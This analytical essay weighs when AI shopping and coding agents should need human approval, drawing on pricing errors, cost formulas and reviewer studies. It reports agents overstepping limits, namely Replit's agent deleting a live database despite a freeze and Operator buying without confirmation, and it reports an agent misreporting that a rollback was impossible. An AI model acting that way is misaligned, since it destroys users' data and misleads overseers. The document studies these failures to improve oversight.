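| 30% off 20 phone cases at $4 | Stops | Stops | Passes | Passes |
| 30% off 300 lamps at $40 | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| 24% off the lamps each day for three days | Passes | Passes | Stops | Stops |
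| 20% off 1,000 different gadgets at $100, with five of each in stock | Passes | Passes | Passes | Stops |
| 2.5% off ten watches at $5,000 | Passes | Passes | Stops | Stops |

The gadget case is the most worrying. Each price cut puts only $100 at stake, but the whole sale gives up $100,000, which only a total across the shop would reveal. A large retailer would pass a $1,000 total early in the day, so the limit has to grow with the size of the business. A money limit can also flag harmless changes, as in the watch example, where a jeweller may make 2.5% adjustments all week without any cause for concern.

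A dollar amount is also a poor measure of the harm from a price rise. If a seller raises a lamp's price by $10.50, to $50.50, the likely harm is that fewer people buy it or that buyers with no alternative overpay, not that the seller loses $10.50 on every lamp. A furniture maker who builds to order also has no stock count to multiply the price change by.

A workable compromise would require approval when a product's price has moved by more than 25% since the previous day and more than $1,000 is at stake, or when the total at stake across the shop exceeds a limit set for that business. This rule would let the phone cases and probably the watches through, but stop the gadget sale until someone approved it. The 24% daily cuts could still go through without approval. Measuring the percentage over a week would catch them on the second day, when the lamp would be 42% below its starting price. But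 each added condition makes the rule harder for sellers to predict and for outsiders to check.

Every threshold in the table can also delay a correction. Raising the lamps' price from $2.80 back to $40 is a 1,329% increase, with $11,160 at stake by the same calculation. Under the sample rule, software that spotted the error would have to wait for a person's approval while buyers kept ordering at $2.80. The rule therefore needs an exception for restoring a price that a person had already accepted.

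### How AI developers draw the line

AI developers mostly choose by type of action and set no thresholds. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for people building agents that operate websites and desktop software, has three levels as of mid-2026. At the strictest level, the user takes over and does the step. This applies to the last step of changing a password and to bypassing a browser's safety warning. At the middle level, the agent asks immediately before actions such as deleting data, changing account permissions, posting on the user's behalf or confirming a financial transaction. At the lightest level, which covers logging in to a site the user named and uploading files, the user's original request can be enough if it explicitly allows the action.

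According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company also trained ChatGPT agent, which browsed and shopped for users, to refuse some tasks outright, such as transfers between financial accounts. In OpenAI's tests of high-stakes financial tasks, the agent refused 89% of the time.

OpenAI's guide also tells developers not to ask for confirmation at the start if the agent can still make safe progress, and to ask just before the risky step. A request should explain the action and its risk. It may cover several actions if they are imminent and well defined, but not unclear future steps. One request could therefore cover a finished batch of 200 listings, but a blanket yes to "run my shop this month" would not count as approval.

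These levels work well for the rare actions among the six shop actions. A refund is a financial transaction, so the agent would ask for approval each time. The guide doesn't mention changes to payout accounts, but it treats financial information as sensitive data that generally needs specific consent. A cautious drafter might treat the change like a password and leave the last step to the seller.

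The levels work less well for routine changes. OpenAI's middle level covers "sending, posting, submitting, or otherwise representing the user to a third party", and an agent that edits a price on Amazon's website is arguably submitting something to a third party. Read that way, the guide would require confirmation for a one-cent change. Requiring confirmation makes sense for an assistant that runs a few errands a day, but hardly for one that manages 3,000 products. A marketplace rule could copy OpenAI's types of action but would need to specify amounts as well.

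Approval rules based on the type of action do have one advantage over rules based on amounts, because users can remember them more easily. Someone who knows that the agent always asks before spending money doesn't have to work out whether a purchase exceeds a limit.

Under OpenAI's guide, an agent also needs confirmation just before it runs newly downloaded software, but earlier approval can be enough for entering code that the model wrote. Replit, which sells an AI coding service, takes part of the decision away from the user. Its agent works on a development database, separate from the one that serves the published app, so later changes there don't directly alter live data.

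If approval depends on a list of action types, something has to recognise when an action belongs on the list. In ChatGPT agent, OpenAI trained the model to do this. In the company's 2025 tests, the agent asked before 91% of the relevant actions, though OpenAI thought flaws in the test made this figure understate the true rate. For critical actions, including financial transactions, the rate was between 99.9% and 100%. Newer models have replaced that one, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. But recognising that a message "represents the user" still takes judgement, whereas ordinary software can reliably compare a price with a limit.

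### Two pricing errors

In April 2011 the price of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book, reached $23,698,655.93 on Amazon. Eisen, in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, worked out that two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, were using automatic pricing. Once a day profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and some hours later bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. The product of the two factors is 1.2684, so both prices rose by 26.8% a day.

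The sample rule would have stopped both sellers' changes every day, but only just. If bordeebook had used a factor of 1.25, prices would have risen 24.8% a day, and the rule would never have applied. Yet the two cases are practically the same. Starting from $134.97, the price to which bordeebook later returned, the price would reach its peak in about 51 days at the actual rate and about 55 at the slower one.

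It is less certain that a reviewer would have refused. The first request in such a climb would be to raise the book's price from $134.97 to $171.20, which is believable for a scarce title. After ten days the price would be about $1,455. Requests that showed only the previous day's price would look much the same each time, but adding last month's price would make the error obvious.

The harm was small. Amazon also listed 15 used copies from $35.54, Eisen doesn't mention anyone buying a new one at the inflated price, and both sellers could correct their prices immediately. The main problem was that nobody at either shop seems to have noticed the error for weeks. A weekly list of each shop's most expensive products would have shown it.

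The fault on Amazon's UK site in 2014 did far more damage in an hour. Between 7 and 8 p.m. on Friday, December 12, RepricerExpress, a tool that adjusts sellers' prices automatically, offered some goods for as little as a penny. Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014) reported that the video games retailer Go2Games had already shipped goods worth £10,990.78, for which customers had paid £146.59. Smith (2014), in *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell*, put some sellers' losses at up to $30,000.

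An approval step would clearly have applied here, since a cut from £20 to a penny is a 99.95% reduction. A reviewer would need no expertise to see that the price was wrong. Even if every seller had gone home for the weekend, the old prices would have stayed in place until Monday. Review afterwards would have come too late for many sellers. ChannelX (2014) reported that RepricerExpress had a fix in place by eight o'clock, but by then some sellers had made hundreds of sales.

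Where the approval step took place would have mattered, though. Channel 4 News couldn't establish what caused the fault, but if the same program set the prices and decided which ones needed approval, one fault might have broken both functions. A check by Amazon when the new price arrived wouldn't have depended on the seller's software.

The sample rule could also have slowed the repair. RepricerExpress told sellers at 11:08 that night that it was restoring their original prices, and it had largely finished by early Saturday. Each correction raised a price by far more than 25%, so without an exception for restoring an accepted price, sellers would have had to approve the corrections late on a Friday night while their goods stayed on sale for a penny.

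Many of the penny orders could be reversed. Amazon said it cancelled the vast majority immediately and charged sellers nothing for doing so. The lasting losses came from goods sellers had already shipped. But cancelling orders can also hurt a seller, and Go2Games said its customer ratings fell as a result.

### Two software failures

In July 2025 Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin was building for SaaStr, his community for software entrepreneurs. Fortune (2025) reported that the data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had put the project under a freeze meant to prevent any changes. According to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, the agent was also instructed in a file to show each proposed change and get explicit permission before making it. SaaStr counts eleven further warnings in capital letters.

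An approval rule already covered the deletion, and it was broader than most drafters would write. It failed because it existed only as text for the model to follow, with no separate software to hold the command until Lemkin accepted it. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes his conclusion that there was no way to enforce a freeze in such apps.

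A real approval step would have given Lemkin a chance to refuse, but his decision would have depended partly on how the request described the command. The agent ran "npm run db:push", a name that doesn't suggest deletion to a non-programmer. Its messages afterwards described the database as having appeared empty, so the agent's own summary might have presented the command as harmless. Lemkin would probably have refused a request stating that the command would erase 1,206 executive records from the live database. To produce that warning, the software has to work out a command's effect independently of the agent.

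The incident also complicates the criterion about undoing an action. According to the agent's messages, a rollback, which restores an earlier version, was impossible. Lemkin tried it anyway and it worked. If he had believed the messages, he might have treated a recoverable loss as permanent. A drafter should classify an action as reversible only after someone has tested undoing it, and shouldn't rely on the agent's description.

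In March 2026, after several outages of Amazon's shopping site, an email by Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, reportedly said that more senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*, citing the Financial Times). Amazon told Rogelberg that no such requirement existed. In a public reply, it also called reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools false, and said that only one of the incidents had involved an AI tool and none had involved AI-written code.

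Reports based on internal documents describe a requirement similar to the disputed one. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Treadwell planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that for 90 days engineers had to get two people to review changes to about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* includes a narrower denial, in which Amazon disputes that senior engineers must sign off every AI-assisted change.

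Both accounts could be true if Amazon required two reviewers for every change to critical systems, whether a person or an AI tool wrote it, since that wouldn't be a special rule for AI tools. But this is an inference, and the public evidence doesn't establish exactly what Amazon required.

The reported rule requiring senior sign-off on AI-assisted changes might not have applied to the one incident that Amazon connects with AI, in which an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. If "AI-assisted" means code that AI wrote, the rule would not have covered the change. If it includes advice, the engineer would have had to remember and declare where the idea came from. A senior colleague could then have caught the mistake by knowing the wiki page was out of date or by seeing that the change looked wrong.

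Another outage, on March 5, reportedly cost 6.3 million orders. According to NDTV's description of the internal documents, the cause was a change that someone released without going through the formal documentation and approval process. A reviewer might well have caught the error in time. Requiring a second approval won't help if engineers can still bypass the process.

The reported list of 335 systems is a better trigger for approval than the use of AI. A rule for AI-assisted code would require approval for a spelling correction on a help page if a chatbot had suggested it, but not for a handwritten change that breaks the checkout. Amazon seems to have based its approval rule on consequences in its cloud business too. The Stack reported that the company introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems after a disruption in December 2025.

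The sample rule has the same weakness, since it covers only automated price changes. It would not apply to a seller who types $2.80 instead of $28. Treating software more strictly makes some sense, because a program can repeat an error across 1,000 products in seconds, but a seller can do the same by uploading a spreadsheet with a misplaced decimal point.

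## Calculating whether an approval step is worth its cost

An action can be large, irreversible and unusual, and still not be worth a person's time to check. Whether it is depends on six quantities that a shop can at least guess:

- p, the chance that a proposed action is wrong
- L, the loss if a wrong action goes through, after whatever the seller can recover
- d, the catch rate, meaning the share of wrong actions that the reviewer refuses or corrects
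- c, the cost of one review, including the cost of the delay
- f, the share of right actions that the reviewer wrongly refuses
- V, the value lost by each wrong refusal

Review prevents a loss only if the action is wrong and the reviewer notices, so on average it saves p × d × L per action. It costs c every time, plus V whenever the reviewer refuses something that was right. Approval therefore pays when

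p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × V

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) derives nearly the same rule for people who check figures that software has read from invoices and bank statements. The rule has no separate term for wrong refusals, although Lonkar notes that a practical model may need to include errors introduced during review, among other things.

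The formula assumes that refusing a wrong action avoids the whole loss. It also assumes that reviewers are no better at spotting large errors than small ones, but they probably are, since a lamp priced at $2.80 stands out more than one priced at $36.

The table applies the formula to two kinds of price change. All the inputs are invented, so a shop using the formula should replace them with its own.

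| | Small price change | Bulk price change |
|---|---|---|
| p, chance of error | 0.5% | 1% |
| L, loss from an error | $40 | $20,000 |
| d, catch rate | 60% | 60% |
| c, cost of one review | $0.25 | $15 |
| f, right actions refused | 1% | 1% |
| V, value lost by a wrong refusal | $2 | $500 |
| Review saves, on average | $0.12 | $120 |
| Review costs, on average | $0.27 | $20 |

### Small price changes

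Suppose the shop's agent makes 1,000 small price changes a day. Five are wrong and the reviewer catches three, which saves $120. The reviews cost $250, and the reviewer also rejects some correct changes, which costs about $20 more. The approval step therefore leaves the shop about $150 a day worse off.

The reviewer also refuses about ten correct changes for every three wrong ones. When wrong changes are this rare, even a careful reviewer's refusals are mostly mistakes. Refusing a price change costs only $2 here, but in other settings such mistakes can make review worse than no review. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) simulated reviewers who took over the doubtful cases of an environmental AI system. Without review, 92.7% of the system's decisions were right. Reviewers who were right 95% of the time raised that to 93.6%, but reviewers who were right 90% of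 the time lowered it to 91.3%.

With the other numbers unchanged, reviewing small price changes breaks even when an error costs about $90. If the catch rate falls to 10%, the break-even point rises to about $540.

A cost of $0.25 per review covers 30 seconds of work by someone who earns $30 an hour, with nothing added for delay. At 1,000 reviews a day, the work takes 8 hours and 20 minutes. A reviewer who works eight hours therefore falls 40 reviews behind each day, and 200 price changes are waiting by the end of a five-day week. Cutting each review to 15 seconds lowers its cost to about $0.145, which is still more than it saves, even if the reviewer catches just as many errors.

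Adding agents makes this worse because review capacity doesn't expand when they produce more, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out. The book also describes skimming as a rational response when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote. Developers at large organisations already spend 10–15% of their working hours reviewing code, according to *The End of Code Review* (2026).

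Some firms set a reliability target instead of comparing costs, which can increase the workload. *READY or Not* (2026) calculated how many of an agent's cases people would have to review to meet such targets. When the assumed success rate of human review dropped from 90% to 80%, the average share of cases sent to people rose by 23 percentage points, to 76%, and 311 of 496 deployment policies sent every case to a person. A fixed target therefore requires more review when reviewers are less reliable, whereas the cost formula favors less, and the extra work is unlikely to make reviewers more attentive.

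### Bulk price changes

Now suppose the agent proposes new prices for the whole catalogue once a week. Each review might take 20 minutes of a reviewer's time, costing $15, and cause a delay that costs another $5. Review saves $120 and costs about $20, so the shop gains about $100 each week, and the workload is trivial.

This result depends heavily on the catch rate. A reviewer who catches 10% of the wrong changes saves $20, so the approval step only breaks even. A drafter who doesn't know whether reviewers will catch 10% or 60% can't yet say whether the rule is worth having.

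The $120 saving also depends on nothing else stopping the error. Suppose software already rejects any price below cost, and this stops nine errors in ten. The chance that a change reaching the reviewer is wrong falls from 1% to about 0.1%, so review saves $12 but still costs $20. The errors that get past the software may also be harder for the reviewer to spot.

Both sides can exploit the choice of baseline. A supporter can get $120 by comparing approval with no protection, and a critic can get $12 by comparing it with a good automatic limit. The fair baseline is whatever protection the shop has or could cheaply add. In this example, the limit prevents $180 of expected loss per bulk change, more than the reviewer does.

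### When other people bear the loss

The calculation so far counts every dollar of loss, whoever bears it, but a seller deciding alone would count only its own losses. If there were no automatic limit, a wrong bulk change might cost the seller $2,000 and cost buyers, rivals and the marketplace another $18,000. The review would then save the seller $12 and cost it $20, so the seller would sensibly skip it, even though the review would leave everyone together $100 better off.

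With these numbers, a seller needs to bear about a sixth of the loss before it will choose review. Below that share, better information about the agent's error rate won't change the decision, because the seller has already calculated correctly that review costs it more than it saves. A compulsory rule would make the seller do the review even then.

Another remedy is to make the seller pay for the whole loss. A seller who owed all $20,000 would want the approval step even if no rule required it, and could replace it if a cheaper safeguard became available. Depop's rule on double sales works roughly this way. But a small shop may not have $20,000, and a buyer who lost $15 on a cancelled order may not bother to claim it. It may also be unclear who is liable. Courtney Robinson of the financial-data company Akoya told a panel in June 2026 that liability for shopping agents' actions was still one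 of the big unsolved questions, according to Fortune's *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them* (2026). While that remains unsettled, an approval rule can protect people whom liability doesn't.

Losses to outsiders don't justify every approval rule, though. Reviewing a small price change costs $0.27 and saves only $0.12, even counting everybody's losses. Requiring that review would hurt sellers more than it would help outsiders.

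### Measured error rates

The examples use error rates of 0.5% and 1%. Measured rates for agents vary enormously, mostly because researchers count different things.

The closest estimate of an everyday error rate comes from an old test. Before releasing Operator in January 2025, OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users, such as making purchases and managing email. The model made 13 errors, eight of which users could have reversed within minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe, including an email sent to the wrong person and a medication reminder set for the wrong date. With only 100 tasks, the true rate of errors like these five could have been anywhere from about 2% to 11%. At 5%, review would save an average of $1.20 per action with $40 at stake, easily more than it costs, so asking users to confirm ordinary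 purchases made sense for that model.

OpenAI also said that confirmations cut the risk from these mistakes by about 90%. In a separate test of 607 tasks, the agent asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. If both figures held for the same tasks and confirmations accounted for the whole reduction, users would have had to catch about 98% of the mistakes they were asked about. That seems optimistic, and the 90% may mostly reflect how often the agent asked.

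When an agent fails to ask for approval, the catch rate falls however good the reviewer is. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors they see will catch about 55% of all errors if the agent asks 92% of the time. OpenAI (2025) reported in May that a newer version of Operator asked 94% of the time, and before every financial transaction in the test. By then, Operator had made at least one purchase outside tests without the user's confirmation. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites this as an example of unreliability.

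*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a more demanding test of newer agents, gave them 600 office tasks in which two harmless-looking facts on different pages together made a booking dangerous. In one task, the client was pregnant and should avoid water above 38°C, according to her record, and the spa's page listed a 40°C hot tub. Agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models went ahead with the booking in at most 3.6% of cases. General-purpose agents running on other companies' models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, did so in 17.5% to 91.6%.

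All of those tasks contained a trap, so the percentages are a poor guide to an ordinary day's work. Some of the safest agents also got less done. Claude Opus 5.5 never made the dangerous booking, but it stopped without finishing in 21% of the matching safe tasks. Those unfinished tasks are the same kind of loss as a reviewer's wrong refusals.

In the same study, when a page stated a limit such as "no tour above £250", a DeepSeek model broke it in 93% to 100% of runs, depending on whether its reasoning mode was on. When the limit was in the user's own instructions, the model still broke it in 39% to 61% of runs. A seller's minimum price that exists only as text may not hold, just as the freeze on Lemkin's project didn't, so it shouldn't count as an automatic limit when estimating p.

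XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) found that the best agent completed 20.6% of long computer tasks, which take a skilled person about 1.6 hours on average, compared with 83.5% of the short tasks in an earlier test. Some of these failures may be harmless. An agent that gives up halfway through a price change, for example, may leave the price unchanged. But the agents also guessed when they should have asked the user, and devoted less than 7% of their effort to finding and fixing their own mistakes.

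In *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification*, Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde (2026) separately record when a shopping agent misses something the customer wanted and when it adds something the customer didn't. Only the second is a wrong action that an approval step could stop. Such errors may not be obvious at checkout. *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (2025) found that shopping agents seldom failed at the cart or payment stage and more often chose the wrong variant of a product, such as a laptop with too little memory.

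Replacing an agent with a person probably wouldn't bring the error rate to zero. In *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026), agents ran a simulated online shop for a year, and between 9.2% and 19.1% of their orders ended in a problem such as a cancellation, late shipment or refund. The figure was 12.5% for three people with no experience of running an online shop. Suppliers and customers caused many of these problems, so none of the percentages is an exact value of p.

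None of these studies measures how often an agent gets a price change wrong in a real shop, so sellers need to check a sample of their own agent's changes. Lonkar explains that someone who sees no errors in n independent cases can rule out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above roughly 3/n. After 100 correct price changes, the true error rate could still be 3%, high enough to make reviewing small changes worthwhile. Those reviews are worthwhile only if the error rate is above about 1.1%, and it takes about 270 correct changes in a row to show that the agent is below that rate. If one pricing formula produced all 270, they are weaker evidence, because they would probably all have been right or wrong together.

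### What the formula leaves out

Rare disasters are easy to leave out of L. Suppose one bulk change in 10,000 causes a $500,000 loss. A reviewer who catches 60% of these would save another $30 per change on average, enough to pay for the review by itself. But a shop that reprices once a week would wait 192 years, on average, to see one. It would probably never include such a loss in its estimate, and if it had only $200,000 in the bank, the loss would put it out of business before it could average out over later changes. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% can have a good average.

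The formula also treats each error as a separate event. The RepricerExpress fault of 2014 hit many shops within the same hour, and a shared fault like that would send a burst of approval requests to reviewers who normally see a few. Errors can also spread within one shop if the agent calculates today's prices from yesterday's wrong ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by letting the harm from each unreviewed action grow with the share of actions nobody reviews. The cheapest policy can then be to review some actions, rather than all or none as in the examples above. In the book's illustration, harm per action is a third of the review cost, and the cheapest policy is to review about a fifth of actions. The model is conceptual and its numbers aren't measurements, but it gives the shop with 1,000 small price changes a reason to check some of them. Checking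 a fifth would take an hour and 40 minutes a day.

The value of accountability is harder to estimate. When a named person has approved an action, a buyer or regulator knows whom to ask about it. This is useful even if the reviewer catches few errors, but much less so if the approval was a formality.

Approval records can supply the numbers for the formula. Lonkar recommends recording whether the reviewer caught an error, accepted one, changed something that was already right, or referred a doubtful case to someone else. If someone later audits a sample, the shop can estimate p, d and f instead of guessing. The value of these estimates can justify reviewing a new agent's first few hundred actions even when the reviews cost more than they save.

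Those estimates go out of date. In the bulk example, review costs more than it saves once the error rate falls below about 0.17%. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) shows that a small improvement in an AI system can abruptly change the best policy from checking its work to not checking it. *The End of Code Review*, a position paper, argues that this change has already happened in programming, because AI reviewers leave fewer defects for people to find while human review costs as much as before. That argument holds only if the stakes stay the same. A seller who trusts a better agent may let it reprice the whole catalogue instead of one lamp, so that L rises while p falls.

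The error rate p also may not fall as fast as test scores rise. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over two years and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. A drafter who bases an approval threshold on today's error rate should therefore also set a date for measuring that rate again.

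## Making human review catch errors

In the example of a weekly bulk price change, review paid for itself if the reviewer caught 10% of the wrong changes, and saved six times its cost if the reviewer caught 60%. Critics of approval rules expect a catch rate near 10%, because they think people approve whatever appears on the screen. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, asked what will happen once everyone stops pretending that the human in the loop works as designed.

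The best evidence for this objection comes from an experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is a programming agent that can ask permission before it runs each command. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work with it. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one ordinary permission request to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the dangerous command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

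Anthropic had a stake in the result because it was about to replace these requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had nothing to lose, since they worked in a test environment and the dangerous command never ran. That may have made them careless, although they knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. The decline over a session may partly reflect which testers remained, because those who reached 50 requests may have been clicking quickly from the start.

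Even so, 13.6% is very low. At that rate, the bulk price review would save about $27 and cost $20, and at 5% it would lose money.

### Why reviewers stop looking

Reviewers miss errors partly because of automation bias. When software is usually right, they tend to treat its proposals as answers and look for reasons to agree. They also get used to the requests themselves. If the last 200 were harmless, a reviewer has learned to expect no bad consequences from clicking "approve".

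Hospitals have long used software that alerts doctors when they prescribe two drugs that may be dangerous together. Doctors can override these alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites override rates of 49% to 96% across health systems, with a median of 87%. At one medical centre, staff received an average of 48 alerts per patient admission, and a later review judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts* explains that false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that doctors also miss the alerts that matter.

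But doctors can override an alert and still follow its advice. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a hospital in Medina overrode 92.2% of 7,098 alerts. The most common reason, given in 33% of cases, was that they would monitor the patient as recommended. Another 27.1% said they would adjust the dose as recommended. If these answers were honest, most of the overrides came from doctors who had read the alert and meant to follow its advice. However, doctors can come to choose a reason as automatically as they dismiss an alert.

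Rare errors are also harder to find than common ones. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews experiments in which people searched images for target objects, as airport staff search X-rays of bags. People found a smaller share of the targets when 2% of the images contained one than when 50% did. When targets were rare, they looked at fewer objects in each image and decided sooner that it contained no target. Someone reviewing a shop's agent that gets one price change in 200 (0.5%) wrong has a harder task than those searchers, and improving the agent makes the remaining errors even rarer.

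People who only supervise also lose the knowledge they need to do it well. An approver has to judge each step as an expert would while keeping track of the agent's plan and earlier actions, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that current interfaces don't support that much mental work. An employee hired to approve an agent's lamp prices may never learn which months are slow, which a seller who has priced lamps by hand for ten years knows. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) adds an economic reason to expect decline, since human checking skills become less worthwhile to maintain as automated checking improves.

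### Experiments with more careful reviewers

People don't approve everything, however. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of email and travel. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve or block each action blocked these seven 59.6% of the time and allowed the actions the task required 94.1% of the time.

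They may have checked more carefully than the 59.6% suggests. Thirty of the 34 let the agent phone the airport to confirm the flight, a call nobody had requested but many people might welcome, but only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

Several differences could explain why these participants did so much better than Anthropic's testers. Yan described each action in plain language, including the amount, recipient or data involved. The session had 18 requests instead of dozens, and more than a third of them were out of bounds. The two experiments also used different tasks and people, so comparing them doesn't show how much each factor mattered. But the results do show that the human catch rate isn't fixed, so a drafter can't rely on a single figure.

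Extra checking doesn't guarantee that reviewers will catch an error. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers short tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect the supplied tests didn't reveal. The programmers fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%. They had done some checking beyond the required test in 65 of the 71 cases, but often these checks couldn't have exposed the defect.

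In one task, the agent's code for calculating what a customer owed ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. In five cases across the study, programmers produced output that exposed the defect but didn't recognise it.

The programmers also rated their confidence at least 4 out of 5 on 34 of the 43 defects they failed to fix. A firm therefore can't find its weak reviewers by asking how confident they are.

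Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 employees of a large technology firm use an experimental web agent. When the task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer, even with a person involved. In another task, a participant believed from a log entry that the agent had added three items to a food order, when the basket contained only two.

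The same paper cites a 2024 meta-analysis in which Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two did alone. That is a good reason not to assume that adding a person always helps, but the narrower question for an approval rule is whether the agent does better with a reviewer than without one. A reviewer who catches half of an agent's errors and refuses few correct actions improves the result, even if a perfect program would improve it more.

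The newer experiments can test that narrower question because they count the errors reviewers catch. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts objected to 44% of the wrong ratings, but also to 10% of the correct ones. They caught 29% of the smallest errors and 55% of the largest. At the same overall rates, a shop's reviewer checking 1,000 proposals, 50 of them wrong, would refuse 22 wrong proposals and 95 correct ones.

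### What an acceptance rate can show

Sellers accept over 90% of Seller Assistant's recommendations, but Amazon's *Seller Assistant* page doesn't explain how the company counts acceptances or how many of the recommendations were wrong.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals and 50 of them are wrong. Four reviewers might handle them like this:

| Reviewer | Wrong proposals refused | Right proposals refused | Acceptance rate | Catch rate |
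|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 50 | 0 | 95% | 100% |
| Catches most errors | 30 | 20 | 95% | 60% |
| Refuses 50 at random | 2 or 3 | 47 or 48 | 95% | About 5% |
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |

The first three reviewers have the same acceptance rate, although the third is hardly more useful than the fourth. The rate is little help in judging a reviewer until someone finds out which proposals were wrong.

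If the error rate is known, the acceptance rate sets an upper limit on the share of errors reviewers caught, because they can't have caught more errors than the number of recommendations they rejected. If an audit found that 20% of recommendations were wrong, sellers who accepted 90% could have caught at most half of the errors. If only 2% were wrong, they could have caught all of them.

The acceptance rate also depends on which kinds of recommendation are counted. Amazon says the assistant recommends leaving some slow-selling products as they are and marking down or removing others. Suppose it recommends leaving 80 products alone and marking down 20, and the seller agrees to leave all 80 alone but accepts only 10 of the markdowns. If Amazon counts both kinds, the acceptance rate is 90%, although it is only 50% for markdowns.

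In Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025), Westmoreland, the Amazon vice president in charge of sellers' experience, said the company looks at whether sellers act on recommendations but had not yet specifically measured the effect on sales. Acceptance is a reasonable measure of whether people like a product. EMARKETER's *Amazon uses AI to make its marketplace more efficient* reports a similar but separate figure, that sellers accept more than 90% of the product listings AI drafts for them.

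Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests. Its earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. The increase could mean that people have become less careful or that the agent has improved, and the two figures may not cover the same users or requests. The 97% figure alone is weak evidence that people approve requests carelessly. The experiment with the dangerous command is much stronger evidence because the experimenters knew the right answer.

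The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which shows that they are willing to refuse when a request concerns something they understand and care about. It doesn't prove that they catch more mistakes in plans, since someone may reject a sound plan because they prefer another.

Experienced users also supervise differently. Blockchain News, reporting on a study by Anthropic, says that new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among people who had used it for 750 sessions. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something looks unusual. Counting only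 approvals would miss this kind of supervision. However, interruptions work only if the person is watching, and they can come too late to stop an irreversible action.

### Ask less often, about riskier actions

The obvious remedy for tired reviewers is to send them fewer requests. After the medical centre with 48 alerts per admission redesigned its system, alerts fell by 75% and staff accepted the system more readily. Greater acceptance doesn't necessarily mean fewer drug errors, but warnings that doctors resent are unlikely to work well.

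Too many approval requests can eventually lead users to stop reviewing actions at all. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and users' files. In 80 of them, users had allowed actions to run without asking, some because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests per session. In Claude Code, 62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the type of action most likely to do damage. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that every "always allow" permanently widens what the agent can do unsupervised.

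However, fewer requests didn't help in Yan's experiment. A second group saw only ten of the 18 actions, including all seven that went beyond the task, and blocked 53.9% of those seven, no better than the 59.6% among people who saw everything. A third group, whose own rules decided when the agent asked, saw about 11 requests and blocked about 40%. Eighteen requests in two and a half minutes probably weren't enough to tire anyone, so there was little fatigue to reduce. The case for cutting requests is stronger when a reviewer faces hundreds.

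The choice of which requests need approval also matters. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 small price changes, five of them wrong. If a shop shows the reviewer 20 changes at random, it will usually show none of the wrong ones. If it shows the 20 that are largest or most unusual, these might include four of the five. One request in five would then contain an error, instead of one in 200, so the reviewer would have a reason to look carefully. The fifth error would still get through, so somebody should occasionally check a few of the changes that didn't need approval.

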